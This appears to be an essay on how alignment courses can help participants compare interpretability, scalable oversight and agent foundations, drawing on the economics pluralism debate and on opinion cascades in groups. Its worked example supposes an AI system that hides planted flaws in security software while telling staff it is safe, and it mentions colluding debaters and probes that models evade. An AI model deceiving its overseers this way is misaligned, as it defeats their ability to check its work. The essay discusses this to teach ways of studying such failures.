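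Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that the teaching exercise was one of the participants' favourites. They said it gave them a reason to prepare, which the neglected written exercises of 2021 had not. People seem to do written work when somebody is waiting to hear about it. But the exercise goes badly when one of the pair hasn't prepared. The BlueDot Impact facilitator who wrote the August 2026 guide used to let unprepared people listen in silence, but found that this still disrupted the meeting and that they often came unprepared again. The facilitator now asks them to reschedule. The guide's minimum preparation is the main readings plus 15 to 30 minutes on the exercises.

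In another activity, participants voted on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", then paired up to find the beliefs behind their different votes. Jones found that people agreed too much for this to work well, and tried more controversial statements. Asking participants to choose between agendas could solve the problem without controversial statements. Everyone in a cohort can agree that interpretability, scalable oversight and agent foundations are all worthwhile, but if each person has to divide 100 months of researcher time among the three, they will probably give different answers and have to explain them.

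Jones also noticed that discussions went better when facilitators asked how to improve a proposal than when they asked why it might be insufficient or whether it was useful at all. Nobody measured what participants learned, though. Asking only for improvements would also help people develop an agenda more than it would help them choose between agendas, because sometimes the right conclusion is that an idea isn't worth improving. A facilitator could ask what would have to change for the approach to work, and then whether anyone expects that to happen.

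### Taking a claim apart

Nanda's exercises for forming an inside view are more demanding, and a person can do them alone. The first is to set a timer for five minutes and break a large claim into smaller ones. Nanda divides the claim that reducing the danger from AGI is valuable work into four: AGI will probably arrive within 50 years, it will by default have catastrophic goals, it will probably achieve them if it does, and people can do something today to make this less likely. A person can keep breaking these claims down indefinitely, and each round turns one vague belief into several they can investigate.

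The same could be done with the case for debate:

1. When one system lies, the other can find the flaw in what it said.
2. The other system will point out the flaw instead of letting it pass.
3. The judge can follow the explanation.
4. A system that learned honesty in debates stays honest when nobody is debating it.

Suppose a participant gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Raising the first claim to 95% increases the combined chance only to 49%, while lowering the fourth to 30% cuts it to 15%. A participant who is unsure about the fourth claim should therefore investigate it before reading more about how well AI systems find flaws.

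These totals are a poor way to compare agendas, though. If a sceptic splits the same argument into eight claims and still gives each 80%, debate's total falls to 17%. Smaller claims ought to get higher probabilities, but people may not raise the probabilities enough, so the agenda that someone has examined most closely can look the worst. The list is more useful for finding the weakest claim in each agenda.

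Nanda's other main piece of advice is to understand a view before evaluating it. The participant first builds a version of the argument that its supporters would accept, taking their assumptions as given, and only then looks for faults. To practise understanding, Nanda suggests summarising a reading for at least five minutes, or explaining someone's view back to them. To practise evaluating, the participant picks one of the smaller claims, lists as many objections as possible in five minutes, and then discards the bad ones. One participant in 2021 wanted meetings to follow a similar order, with the group working out why someone might hold an opinion before arguing about whether it was true.

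The order matters because beginners can easily reject agent foundations for sounding strange, or accept interpretability for sounding obvious. Shah doubted that the two steps can be separated so neatly, and held that understanding someone's view includes being able to say how new evidence would change that person's mind. This seems right, and it gives facilitators a quick test. A participant who can describe debate perfectly but doesn't know which result would worry its supporters hasn't understood it yet.

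### Arguing for an assigned side

BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* (2026) describes a much longer format, a four-day residential experiment that the organisation ran from 31 August to 3 September 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Some of the 24 participants were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources on what AI can do and what could go wrong, and debated positions that the organisers assigned. They also compared strategies for responding to advanced AI, discussed organisations in the field, and drafted memos on their own career options.

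A week later BlueDot Impact published *Can you teach context?*, an account by two of its staff, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman. The design of the week makes the title's question hard to answer. Participants did a dozen things in four days and had one-to-one conversations with people working in the field. If they left with better reasons for their plans, the cause might be the debates, the primary sources or a single good conversation over lunch. There were only 24 participants, and their experience varied widely, so even a careful comparison of memos from the first and last days would show little about which activity helped.

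Assigning positions in a debate ensures that somebody argues for the unpopular agenda, even when participants agree too much. People who practise this say it loosens their attachment to their own views. Critics worry that it teaches bad habits, since debaters learn that they can argue for almost anything if nobody makes them support their arguments with evidence. Some debaters think this is a useful lesson.

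A debate can mislead someone choosing an agenda because the better speaker may win regardless of the arguments. A participant who argued well for agent foundations may also come away more convinced by it than the arguments justify. A short second round would help with both problems. Participants drop their assigned sides, and each names the opposing argument they found hardest to answer and says what they would need to find out to know whether it was correct.

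### One comparison worked through

A good comparison needs a situation that is relevant to all three agendas. Suppose a company uses an AI system to write security software that is too complicated for its staff to check line by line. The staff worry that the system could leave a hidden flaw in the software and tell them the software is safe. The company also plans to have the system help build its successor.

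Participants answer four questions about each agenda. A facilitator might prepare the following answers beforehand.

| | Interpretability | Scalable oversight | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failure does it address? | The system knows about the flaw and hides it. | Reviewers reward software that looks safe, so the system learns to produce flaws they miss. | The successor pursues different goals, and nobody has a definition of a goal precise enough to check. |
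| What does it assume? | Knowing about a flaw leaves a trace that researchers can recognise, even in a system they didn't train to deceive. | Exposing a flaw is easier than hiding one, and reviewers can follow the explanation. | A general theory of goals exists, people can find it in time, and it applies to neural networks. |
| What finding would count against it? | Looking inside the system catches no more flaws than studying its output. | As the software gets harder, AI help makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate. | Proposed definitions fail on simple systems, or work only for a system with unlimited computing power. |
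| What experiment comes next? | A blind test on systems that another team has trained, some of them to plant flaws. | A comparison of reviewers working alone, with one AI adviser, and with two AI systems debating. | A test of one definition on small programs whose behaviour researchers can check. |

Weak answers are easiest to spot on the third question. For example, a participant might write that interpretability assumes we can understand models, and that it would fail if we can't. This is true, but it only negates the assumption, without describing anything researchers could observe. The facilitator should ask what researchers would have seen that made them give up. If the participant is stuck, the facilitator can offer one example, such as a detector that works on one model and fails on the next, and ask for another.

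A strong answer describes a result that could really happen. For example, suppose another team uses several training methods to train 20 copies of the system, ten of them to plant flaws. Interpretability researchers examine the insides of all 20 to identify which were trained to plant flaws, while a second group sees only the software and can ask the systems questions. Guessing would get about ten right. If the interpretability researchers get 16 right and the second group gets 15, looking inside added very little in this test.

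The facilitator should ask this participant whether such a result counts against interpretability or only against the tools the researchers used, rather than simply offer congratulations. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), which the research organisation FAR.AI published to summarise a July meeting of nearly 200 people, mentions interpretations that assume the wrong structure and probes that models learn to evade. The facilitator can bring up these failures and ask how many more it would take to change the participant's mind. A participant who answers that no number would be enough is committed to interpretability regardless of the evidence, and it is useful to notice this before spending two years on it.

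On scalable oversight, a typical weak answer is that the two debating systems might collude. This is a serious objection, but as stated it could explain away any result. The facilitator should ask what collusion would look like in the data. For example, debate might work well when the two systems come from different companies and badly when they are copies of each other, which the participant could test by comparing the two kinds of pairs.

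In a strong answer, the participant specifies in advance what debate has to beat. Suppose reviewers judge 200 pieces of software in each condition, half of them with planted flaws. They are right 60% of the time working alone, 71% with one AI adviser, and 72% with a debate. Debate looks clearly better than working alone, but its advantage over a single adviser is only one percentage point, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. The experiment therefore supports giving reviewers AI help but provides almost no evidence for choosing debate over a single adviser. The participant should also ask whether the adviser was honest, because the company is worried about advisers that hide flaws. The facilitator could ask what the participant would conclude if debate had a ten-point advantage on easy software and none on the hardest.

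Participants tend to give two weak answers about agent foundations. One is that nobody can test it. The other is that it fails if powerful AI arrives first, which confuses being late with being wrong. These two problems call for different responses, since more researchers might reduce the delay but would not correct a mistaken theory. The facilitator should separate them and then ask for the smallest system on which a theory of goals could be wrong.

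One strong answer uses a maze. Researchers train a small program to reach the exit, which is in the top right corner of every training maze. The program might be aiming for the exit or for the corner, and its behaviour so far fits both. A good definition of a goal should let researchers work out which it is before anyone moves the exit. If the definition gives no answer or the wrong one, that counts against it. The facilitator might reply that an interpretability researcher could look for the same thing inside the program, and then ask what the theory adds. The participant could answer that the researcher needs to know what to look for. They should also admit that success in a maze would be weak evidence about a system that writes security software.

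The fourth question is a little unfair to agent foundations, because much of the work in that field is definitions and proofs. Facilitators should accept another kind of next step, such as checking whether a theorem still holds when the agent has limited time to think, but they should still require a step that could fail.

### Comparing the answers

After participants have done the three separate analyses, the facilitator should ask what the answers have in common, in keeping with what Alfieri and colleagues found. Both the interpretability test and the oversight test depend on planted flaws. Planting them means the experimenters know the right answer, unlike on the benchmarks described in the Seoul summary, where models have already overtaken the expert graders. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws a system has an incentive to hide. If so, both agendas will look better than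 they are, and for the same reason. A participant who studied them in separate weeks could easily miss this.

Then each participant divides the 100 months of researchers' time among the three agendas and writes down one finding that would make them move at least 20 months. Someone who gives interpretability 60 might move 30 of them to scalable oversight if the group that saw only the software did equally well in the blind test. Someone who gives agent foundations 50 because they expect future systems to work quite differently should say what evidence would change their mind about that. The facilitator can't say which division is correct, but can object when the months don't follow from the reasons, such as when a participant who thinks powerful AI is two years away gives most of the time to a theory they expect to take 20 years.

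All this would fit into one two-hour call. A cohort of nine could split into groups of three, with each member preparing a different agenda beforehand. The session would take 96 minutes: ten for private guesses, 21 for teaching one another, 25 for the four questions, ten for dividing the months and 30 for discussion. Everyone would need a short reading on all three agendas as well as a longer one on their own, because otherwise they could not challenge the person teaching them. BlueDot Impact would also have to put back some reading on agent foundations.

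A course that can't spare a meeting for this could adapt an existing exercise. In BlueDot Impact's current technical course, participants each study one company's safety tests. They could each say which test result would have stopped the company they studied from releasing its latest model, and then compare answers.

Doing the comparison once probably isn't enough, since people revise their views as they read. *Retrospective*, a review of the 2023 fellowship run by PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, describes a format that a course could copy. Fellows submitted reports at the start, middle and end, each with their research goal, their plan, an explanation of how the work would help, and a premortem. The organisers believed this was very helpful, though they didn't compare it with any alternative. Participants in a survey course could fill in the table in the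 first week, mostly with guesses, and correct it after each unit without deleting the old answers. By the last week they would have a dated record of every time they changed their mind about an agenda, and could check how often they did so because of an argument rather than because the facilitator seemed to favour the agenda.

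## What economics teaching shows about presenting rival schools

Economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether students should compare rival theories in this way. In 1992 the *American Economic Review* carried a petition for "a new spirit of pluralism". Four Nobel laureates signed it. Pluralism in this debate usually means teaching more than one school of thought.

Most universities teach neoclassical economics, which explains prices and behaviour by working out what people and firms would choose if they weighed costs against benefits. The rival schools, which economists call heterodox, include Marxian, feminist and ecological economics, and post-Keynesian economics, which treats uncertainty and unstable credit as central.

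### The students' complaint

The campaigns grew after the financial crisis of 2008. In 2011 some Harvard students walked out of Gregory Mankiw's introductory course, the basis of textbooks that universities use worldwide. Students at Manchester founded the Post-Crash Economics Society in December 2012, and in April 2014 they published a report on their own degree, with a foreword by Andy Haldane of the Bank of England. The society complained that the university had made neoclassical economics "the sole object of study", which suppressed the criticism that economists need.

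An open letter from the International Student Initiative for Pluralism in Economics (ISIPE) followed in May. The letter, *An International Student Call For Pluralism In Economics* (2014), called pluralism "a matter of democracy", and 65 student groups from 30 countries soon supported it. The groups wanted courses to cover several schools, use qualitative as well as quantitative methods, and draw on other disciplines. In *Angry Economics Students Are Naive* (2014), the economist John Kay wrote that the students were naive but mostly right.

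They have kept making this complaint since the crisis. The Manchester society and Rethinking Economics, an international network of student campaigners, later graded 43 theory modules. Rethinking Economics' *Is Economics Education Fit for the 21st Century?* reports that only two discussed ecological sustainability. But a course could cover sustainability thoroughly from a single school's point of view, so this finding doesn't show whether the modules presented rival schools.

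### Tools first

For *Mainstream economists on the defensive* (Alberti, 2012), a journalist asked more than a dozen prominent American economists, many of them heads of department, why they taught one school. Some said that time was short and departments had to choose what to offer. Michael Salemi of the University of North Carolina argued that students learn only when a course has fewer topics and those topics are connected. He also thought a graduate who could do a basic cost-benefit analysis would get a job ahead of one who could talk intelligently about Marx. Harvard's John Campbell didn't want to spend much time on "fringe views" early in a student's education. John Siegfried of Vanderbilt asked who would decide which alternatives to include.

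Some of the answers were weaker. Gene Grossman of Princeton compared teaching the other schools to giving equal weight to flat-earth theories, then admitted to not being sure what those schools consisted of. The head of department at San Diego thought students would benefit from hearing more about them, but didn't teach them because nobody had taught her. People who don't know a theory have little basis for dismissing it. The argument about time, however, would apply even if every school were equally good.

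Siegfried later made a more careful case with David Colander, a historian of economic thought whom Alberti had quoted among the critics. *What Does Critical Thinking Mean in Teaching Economics* divides critical thinking into "little-think", which is learning to use a field's models and methods, and "big-think", which is asking where those models fail. Siegfried and Colander consider both necessary because a critic who hasn't learned the models is only an armchair commentator, and experts who don't ask where their models fail claim to know more than they do.

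The minimum wage, one of their examples, shows why the tools might have to come first. In the standard model, an employer won't pay someone more than that person's work is worth, so some people lose their jobs if the legal minimum is above that amount. Students who know the model can do more than reject this conclusion if they dislike it. They can see that the conclusion depends on employers competing for workers, and ask what happens in a town with one large employer.

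Evidence against the simple prediction also came from inside the mainstream. David Card found that raising the minimum wage had little effect on employment, using statistical methods that any neoclassical economist would recognise. He later gave up the subject, partly because he had lost friends over it. Some of them felt he had betrayed economics, according to a 2006 interview that Javdani and Chang (2023) quote in *Who said or what said?* Students can learn to criticise a school from within, though doing so in public may take some courage.

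A bigger problem with the tools-first approach is that many students never reach the second stage. A student who takes one economics course will learn the model of the minimum wage and may never take the course that questions it. Tim Thornton, who directs a small school of political economy in Melbourne, therefore proposes the opposite approach in *The Case for Genuine Pluralism in Economics Education* (Thornton, 2026). He argues that the less economics a student will study, the more pluralist it should be. Under this rule, a student who takes only one course should take a survey.

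### One framework or several

Samuel Bowles proposed a middle position in the Financial Times (2018). He agreed with the critics that undergraduate economics was too narrow but thought their remedy was too limited. They wanted what he called pluralism by juxtaposition, in which a course presents the schools side by side and students compare them. Bowles preferred pluralism by integration, in which the teacher combines insights from several schools and disciplines into one framework.

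Bowles and Wendy Carlin developed the distinction in a 2020 article. They granted that juxtaposition can teach students to criticise ideas from different points of view. But they warned that it can turn the subject into a "paradigm tournament" with few shared concepts, whose graduates can talk about economics but can't do it. They pointed to Paul Samuelson, who had concluded that classical theory was a poor guide when many people were out of work. His textbook, the most influential of the twentieth century, combined Keynes's ideas with the older theory instead of presenting the two as rivals.

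Bowles and Carlin are closely associated with CORE, a project whose free online textbook, *The Economy*, takes the second approach. By 2020, 310 universities in 63 countries had adopted the book. It starts from game theory and the ways markets fall short of the ideal, instead of from supply and demand. Its treatment of employment shows how integration works. An employer can't write a contract that specifies how hard someone will work, so the firm pays enough that the worker would be worse off losing the job. This single model combines Marx's interest in power at work with Ronald Coase's view of the firm as a hierarchy, and students can draw and solve it without having to decide whether Marx or Coase was right.

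Many pluralists object to this. In 2014 Rethinking Economics welcomed CORE's livelier teaching but said it did not meet the students' demands, because they had asked to debate the schools and CORE gave them one narrative. openDemocracy's *Will the real rethinkers please stand up?* raised the same objection to Bowles's newspaper article. Thornton compares CORE to fusion cooking, which may use ingredients from everywhere but still serves one dish. He adds that philosophers of science already use "integration" for theories that continue to exist side by side, so Bowles and Carlin's use of the word can confuse readers.

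Heterodox economists often say that the schools disagree about basic concepts, including what probability means when people are predicting one another's behaviour. If so, an author who integrates two schools into one model has to favour one of them, and students won't see that choice.

In *Should We Change How We Teach Heterodox Economics?*, Carment (2026), a heterodox teacher writing from the University of Sydney, disagrees with the campaigners. The university's political economy programme introduces students to the schools one after another, and he worries that this trains them to defend a favourite school against the others. He teaches that banks create money when they lend, because he thinks the idea is true and explains financial crises, and he doesn't mind if students forget that it is post-Keynesian. He would organise courses around problems such as inflation or housing, and bring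 in whichever tools help.

Thornton's best answer concerns inflation. Carment suggested going straight to the work of Isabella Weber, who traces much of the inflation after the pandemic to firms raising their profit margins. Thornton replies that Weber may be wrong, since Marc Lavoie, a leading post-Keynesian, has criticised this explanation. Students who had learned only Weber's account couldn't judge between the two. This seems right, but it is an argument for teaching rival explanations of inflation, which a course organised around problems could do quite easily without spending a week on each school.

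The two are closer in practice than they sound. Carment would still begin with the schools, because first-year students need to learn that economists disagree and because schools give a course a structure that beginners can follow. An integrated course is harder to follow, and he quotes a reviewer's fear that students without much tutoring will struggle with CORE. So the main remaining disagreement about beginners is with the mainstream departments that would teach the tools first.

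### What the surveys of students found

After three decades, there is still little evidence about which order works better. Mearman, Wakeley and colleagues (2009), in *Does pluralism in economics education make better educated, happier students?*, found that heterodox economists had mostly argued for pluralism or produced teaching materials for it, and had seldom tested it. In the paper's focus groups with 23 students at five British universities, the vast majority preferred studying a range of perspectives. Several said it had made them better at arguing or more critical, but a few found it confusing.

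These students had volunteered, mostly through teachers sympathetic to heterodox economics. All of the groups had learned at least some heterodox economics, but only one came from an explicitly pluralist programme. In an earlier online survey by some of the same researchers, students seldom mentioned "debate" when asked what they had found useful or wanted more of, so the campaigners may not have been typical.

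The fullest survey of graduates comes from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, a small liberal arts institution in New York State. *Pluralism at Work* (Cooper and Ramey, 2011), which became a journal article in 2014, reports 238 replies from about 700 people who had studied economics there over roughly a decade. Graduates rated how well the programme had prepared them in eight areas, and how much each had mattered since.

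| Skill | Rated their preparation 4 or 5 out of 5 | Rated its importance 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 79% | 84% |
| Critical thinking | 78% | 87% |
| General knowledge of the economy | 76% | 55% |
| Written communication | 69% | 80% |
| Verbal communication | 68% | 88% |
| Research skills | 68% | 55% |
| Specific knowledge of the economy | 63% | 47% |
| Quantitative skills | 62% | 63% |

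Cooper and Ramey, who taught in the department, conclude that it does better than a single-school programme would. The survey can't show this, because they didn't ask graduates of such a programme the same questions. They acknowledge that the survey wasn't designed to assess pluralism. People who have done well since college may credit their degree for their critical thinking, whatever the degree contained.

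In a 2008 national survey of economics students, 65% of the 68 respondents from colleges that teach rival theories called the major highly successful at teaching critical thinking, against 57% nationally. That gap is within the margin of error, which is about 12 points either way for so few students. The gap was much larger for the ability to communicate, at 46% against 25%, but small classes might explain it just as well as teaching rival theories.

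It is also unclear how much these students saw the schools presented as rivals. The major required only one course on heterodox schools, usually taken after the standard theory courses, though lecturers also discussed other views in the rest of their teaching. The department's stated aim was to expose students to alternative viewpoints, not to set them against each other. Someone who wants to teach the tools first and the alternatives later could therefore cite the department's good ratings as support.

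Dickinson College in Pennsylvania went further in 1985 and rebuilt its programme around "contending perspectives". Mearman and colleagues report that Charles Barone, who worked on the reform, argued that students became better critical thinkers and performed better in policy debates. That is closer to a claim about reasoning, but Barone was an advocate describing his own programme. Nobody seems to have given the same unfamiliar argument to students from pluralist and conventional programmes and compared their responses. Cooper and Ramey's department had started giving beginners part of a standard economics test before and after their first course. They had not yet analysed the results, and the test was multiple choice, so it would be a poor measure of how students handle a disagreement.

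### Changing the name on a statement

There is better evidence that economists judge ideas partly by their source. Javdani and Chang showed 15 statements by prominent economists to 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with doctorates. For each statement, all participants read the same wording but were randomly shown the name of a mainstream economist, the name of someone further from the mainstream, or no name.

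Average agreement was 7.3% lower with the less mainstream name than with the mainstream one, and 11.3% lower with no name. These shifts are modest, about a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. But removing the name reduced agreement with all 15 statements, and switching to the less mainstream name reduced agreement with 12. When asked afterwards how people should evaluate such a statement, 82% of participants said by its content alone.

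Javdani and Chang describe this as ideological bias together with deference to authority. Authority seems to matter a good deal, since economists agreed more with a statement when it carried a less mainstream name than when it carried no name. If they simply disliked heterodox economists, they should have agreed more with the anonymous version.

Some of this could be reasonable, because a reader who can't check a claim should usually trust it more when it comes from someone with a good record. Javdani and Chang tested that explanation in a 2019 working paper and found little support for it. Changing the name didn't alter how confident people were in their ratings. It also affected specialists in the subject about as much as everyone else, although they should have needed the name less. The effect also varied with people's politics.

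Pluralists can take this as a sign that training in one school leaves economists less open-minded than they believe. But the experiment didn't compare economists with pluralist and conventional training, so it can't show that studying more schools would help. Teaching by school could even make students less open-minded, because it gives them a label for every idea. A lecturer could keep the benefits of comparison by handing out the rival explanations of inflation without names, and revealing the names and schools only after students have said which explanation they find stronger and why.

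### "Every school has a point"

William Perry, a psychologist who ran student counselling at Harvard, described another way comparison can go wrong. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, he interviewed students at the end of each college year about their views of knowledge. He concluded that they tend to pass through four broad stages, which he called dualism, multiplicity, relativism and commitment.

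The minimum wage illustrates Perry's stages. A dualist wants the lecturer to say whether it reduces employment and is annoyed when the lecturer won't. A student at the multiplicity stage has learned that economists disagree and decides that one opinion is as good as another. National Louis University's *Intellectual Development* gives a typical complaint from this stage, that an instructor can't fairly mark work that is only a matter of opinion. Relativism sounds similar, but in Perry's sense it is much more demanding. The student asks how high the minimum is, how much power employers have and what the evidence shows, and finds that some answers hold up better than others in a given case. Commitment means taking a position while knowing that it might be wrong.

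A survey of rival schools is a good way to move students out of dualism, but it may leave them at multiplicity, able to say what each school gets right but unwilling to say that any is mistaken. One student in the focus groups described economics as entirely grey, a subject where "you can argue whatever you want" if you have something to support it. Mearman and colleagues read this as a sign of good judgment, because the student wanted support for opinions. The remark could equally be a sign of multiplicity, since a clever student can find some support for almost anything.

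June Lapidus, who taught both statistics and economics, describes a related mistake in *But which theory is right?* (2011), comparing economics students who want the right answer with statistics students who have trouble telling uncertainty from relativism. If a poll puts a candidate at 52%, give or take three points, nobody knows the exact figure, but 30% is still a bad guess. Economists are likewise uncertain about the minimum wage, but some claims about it are much less well supported than others. Lapidus also warns that students can easily replace neoclassical economics with whichever theory their professor prefers, which would return them to dualism with a different authority.

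Perry's scheme can't show how often any of this happens. Nearly all the students in his sample were men at one elite university, and they weren't studying rival schools of economics. A person can also be at different stages in different subjects, so a physicist who is used to weighing evidence might still treat economic theories as matters of taste.

Mearman and colleagues suggest requiring students to take a position in essays that start small and count for more as the course goes on, with detailed comments on how they could have argued better. In *Rethinking The Pluralist Agenda In Economics Education* (2009), Robert Garnett argues that pluralists should care most about whether students can reach reasoned conclusions under uncertainty, and less about how many schools the syllabus includes. A mainstream department could accept that goal too, and pursue it by teaching disagreements within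 neoclassical economics.

Like economics courses, alignment courses risk leaving participants able to say only that every agenda has a point. Having them defend a choice against a specific objection should help here too. The argument for teaching the tools first applies only to shared skills such as programming and statistics. Alignment has no settled core comparable to supply and demand, so a course that began with one agenda's methods would favor that agenda from the start.

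## Whose opinions participants leave with

A course can favour a research agenda without arguing for it, through the readings it assigns and the people it brings together. Critics of survey courses suspect that participants absorb the field's prevailing opinions this way, and learn enough vocabulary to present those opinions as their own.

### A participant without an opinion

The fullest first-hand account is by a data scientist in Finland, who in 2022 described her attempts to decide how worried to be about AI. She had a master's degree in computer science and about five years' experience of machine learning, and she helped organise a local group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which people in the field often recommend, and took the AGI Safety Fundamentals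 course. Afterwards she knew the vocabulary and most of the arguments that enthusiasts knew, but she still had no coherent view.

She couldn't work out why other people believed what they did. When she disagreed with friends, they sent her articles that rarely addressed her doubt. Eventually she asked what they had read before they were convinced. Most of them had always thought the problem important and had started reading for that reason. She then used the course's chat to look for people who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in safety. Three replied, and all named *Superintelligence*, which had made her take the danger less seriously.

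She was also afraid of what she might conclude. If the danger was real, her teachers and most of her colleagues were wrong, and she would probably have to change jobs. If it wasn't, a movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. She found the second possibility worse, and noticed that she was avoiding any conclusion in case she reached that one.

She also had few conversations in which she could safely be confused. In her cohort she adopted a more confident persona, one who used the right slang and didn't mind loose comparisons between software and people. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. The persona let her take part, but what she learned in discussion changed only the opinions she voiced in that persona, not her own. When she finally asked her friends whether they would mind if she never formed a view, they talked for a few hours,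 and her friends said they wouldn't mind and weren't surprised.

A better reading list would have helped only with the first of these problems. Her account also suggests that the critics may be blaming courses for opinions participants already had when they applied. BlueDot Impact invited people to its early 2023 course to "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments", and told them they would meet others "excited to help mitigate risks from future AI systems". Someone who doubted there was much risk might not have applied.

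### Who chooses the readings

A course has more influence over which agendas people hear about. BlueDot Impact's 2023 course had a unit on agent foundations, but its October 2024 course did not. BlueDot Impact's list of topics left out of the October course also includes cooperative AI, which is about what happens when several AI systems interact, and shard theory. Shard theorists think a trained system has many separate drives, each active in particular situations, much as hunger affects people's decisions around lunchtime. They reject the idea that it pursues one specified goal. Omitting shard theory matters more than omitting cooperative AI, because participants then miss an objection to the way the course described AI systems' goals.

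Including objections only as optional reading doesn't help much. Jones found that an optional item rarely had more than 20 readers in the March 2024 course. At MIT, MAIA lists the essay "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" as recommended reading, which participants can easily skip.

Participants also influence the choice, because they rate each reading out of five and BlueDot Impact looks for replacements for the least popular. In March 2024, 91% of the core readings averaged more than four. One person gave an article a very low rating because it "just wasn't super convincing". Jones noted that many others had found it convincing, and listed the comment among feedback that was mostly hard to act on. That response is understandable from someone revising a whole course in a few months. But if organisers keep what participants like, and most participants arrive already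 worried about AI, the readings may gradually become more agreeable to them without anyone intending it.

Some participants wanted more disagreement. Clifford, in *Thread*, asked people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals what they thought of it. One wished it had more counter-arguments to the usual case for AI risk, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some. Another had hoped for arguments on both sides and found so few that the course "didn't change my mind much", but still thought it was worth the time for what it taught about the field. These are only two comments, but Woodside reached the same conclusion about ML Safety Scholars.

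Organisers may answer that good counter-arguments are hard to find. The question came up in the comments on *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, a lecturer's syllabus for a 15-week university course planned for autumn 2023. One commenter noticed that nearly all the required reading came from people with similar views. Another suggested adding Yann LeCun, an eminent AI researcher who dismisses fears of catastrophe. A third didn't want to give much room to criticism they considered unreasonable, however famous the critic. Another reply pointed to a thoughtful reviewer of the debate who had found so little good criticism that LeCun's ranked among the best.

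The people judging the critics' arguments were mostly convinced already, and would probably find those arguments weak whether or not they are. The first commenter made a more practical request: that the lecturer tell students whether a claim was almost undisputed, a firm belief of the lecturer's that colleagues might think crazy, or just a best guess. Someone running a survey course could label every reading this way in an afternoon.

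The shortage is also much less of an excuse when participants are choosing which agenda to join, because the people working on other agendas can serve as well-informed critics of each one, and they take the danger from AI seriously. An organiser could ask an interpretability researcher to choose the best objection to scalable oversight, and a scalable oversight researcher to choose the best objection to interpretability.

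### One book with one thesis

Lens Academy, a free online school, took the opposite approach in 2026 and built a six-week introductory course around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's title states its thesis. Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* argues that good introductions to the subject barely exist and that a chapter of this book is often the best one available. The course's creators also think the book worries newcomers more reliably than anything else they know of. Their evidence is thin, consisting of a trial book club that seemed to go very well and several people who mentioned the book when they applied to another programme.

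Lens Academy complains that most introductory courses touch on many topics, so people finish them familiar with the ideas but often unable to explain why alignment is hard. It says it wants to measure whether people can explain a concept and apply it in a new situation, instead of whether they have opened the article.

The creators admit that the book doesn't explain the arguments and evidence behind its claims in much depth. It uses parables and analogies, and it is less persuasive to people who already know the field. They attribute this to its being written for a general audience. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the argument had gaps that experienced readers could see and newcomers couldn't. A study could test this by giving newcomers the best objections along with the book and counting how many were still persuaded. The creators hope the book will convince enough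 readers to bring about a worldwide pause in developing superintelligence. A persuasive book is a sensible choice for that purpose, whether or not its readers become better at judging research.

Even so, participants in this course may get more practice at questioning an argument than they would in many surveys. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, by someone who took the course, describes how participants finish each chapter by writing down everything they remember, then say what confused them, which claims they doubted and which assumptions they noticed. They answer questions about the content only after that, and an AI tutor comments on their reasoning. They also know whose opinion they are studying, because the author's name is on the book's cover. The organisers' opinions are harder to see in a survey course, since participants can't easily tell what was left out.

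However, a beginner can doubt a claim without knowing the best alternative, and one book is unlikely to supply it. Lens Academy's founder told the participant that the school's other courses use dozens of sources and that this one would probably gain some more, mainly about the field and what people might do next. Lens Academy has since offered a course adapted from a reading list by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, in which participants forecast AI progress and examine different strategies for preventing a takeover. The book is therefore more of an entry point than a complete education, and its readers will still need to meet somebody who disagrees with it.

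### How agreement spreads in a group

Participants also influence one another, whatever they read. Suppose five of them have to choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each would be right 70% of the time alone. If they judge independently and then vote, the chance that exactly three are right is about 31%, exactly four 36%, and all five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the first person answers and the other four copy, the group is right only 70% of the time. It will also be unanimous, so it will look more reliable than the group that judged independently.

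People can copy each other's opinions without being timid or lazy, in what is called an information cascade. Suppose people answer in turn, and the first two say a detector's result is sound. The third has privately concluded that it isn't. But each of the first two is as likely to be right as the third, so their two opinions outweigh one, and the third person sensibly agrees with them. Everyone after that does the same, and the group never hears what the later speakers thought.

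When five people all reason this way, little accuracy is lost, because the majority is still right 82% of the time. The loss grows with the size of the group. A majority of 25 people voting independently would be right 98% of the time, but if they answered in turn it would be right about 84% of the time, and adding more people would barely help. This way of reasoning could therefore do more harm in a field where thousands of newcomers watch what earlier newcomers chose than in a single cohort.

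Cascades can lead towards scepticism too. Some of the Finnish data scientist's friends told her they had become less worried about AI because she knew the subject and didn't seem worried. She considered her own remarks hesitant rambling.

The meetings partly protect against copying. In the voting exercise in BlueDot Impact's March 2024 session plan, participants spend five minutes voting alone, on gut feeling, before they talk in pairs for ten minutes and then as a group. But they enter their votes in a shared document, so they can probably see other people's answers while they are still deciding. Collecting the votes privately and showing them all at once would fix this with no downside. The group discussion then starts with one or two people summarising what their pair said, which gives those people an early chance to sway the group.

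Discussion can also do better than a vote. In the arithmetic above, people share only their conclusions, but in a meeting they can give reasons, and one person who has spotted a flaw in an experiment may convince four who missed it. One participant who answered Clifford valued being able to say things that made no sense and be corrected. That works when somebody can explain the mistake. People also have to voice their doubts, and the data scientist spent much of her course hiding hers.

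So discussion probably moves a cohort towards the first case on questions such as whether a result supports a claim, and towards the second on questions such as which agenda is most promising. Nobody can demonstrate the answer to that kind of question, so the most confident or best-connected person is likely to sway the others. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of participants' private opinions before and after a meeting. BlueDot Impact may already have some of the evidence, because its plan ends the voting exercise by asking everyone to write down where they changed their opinion or became more confident.

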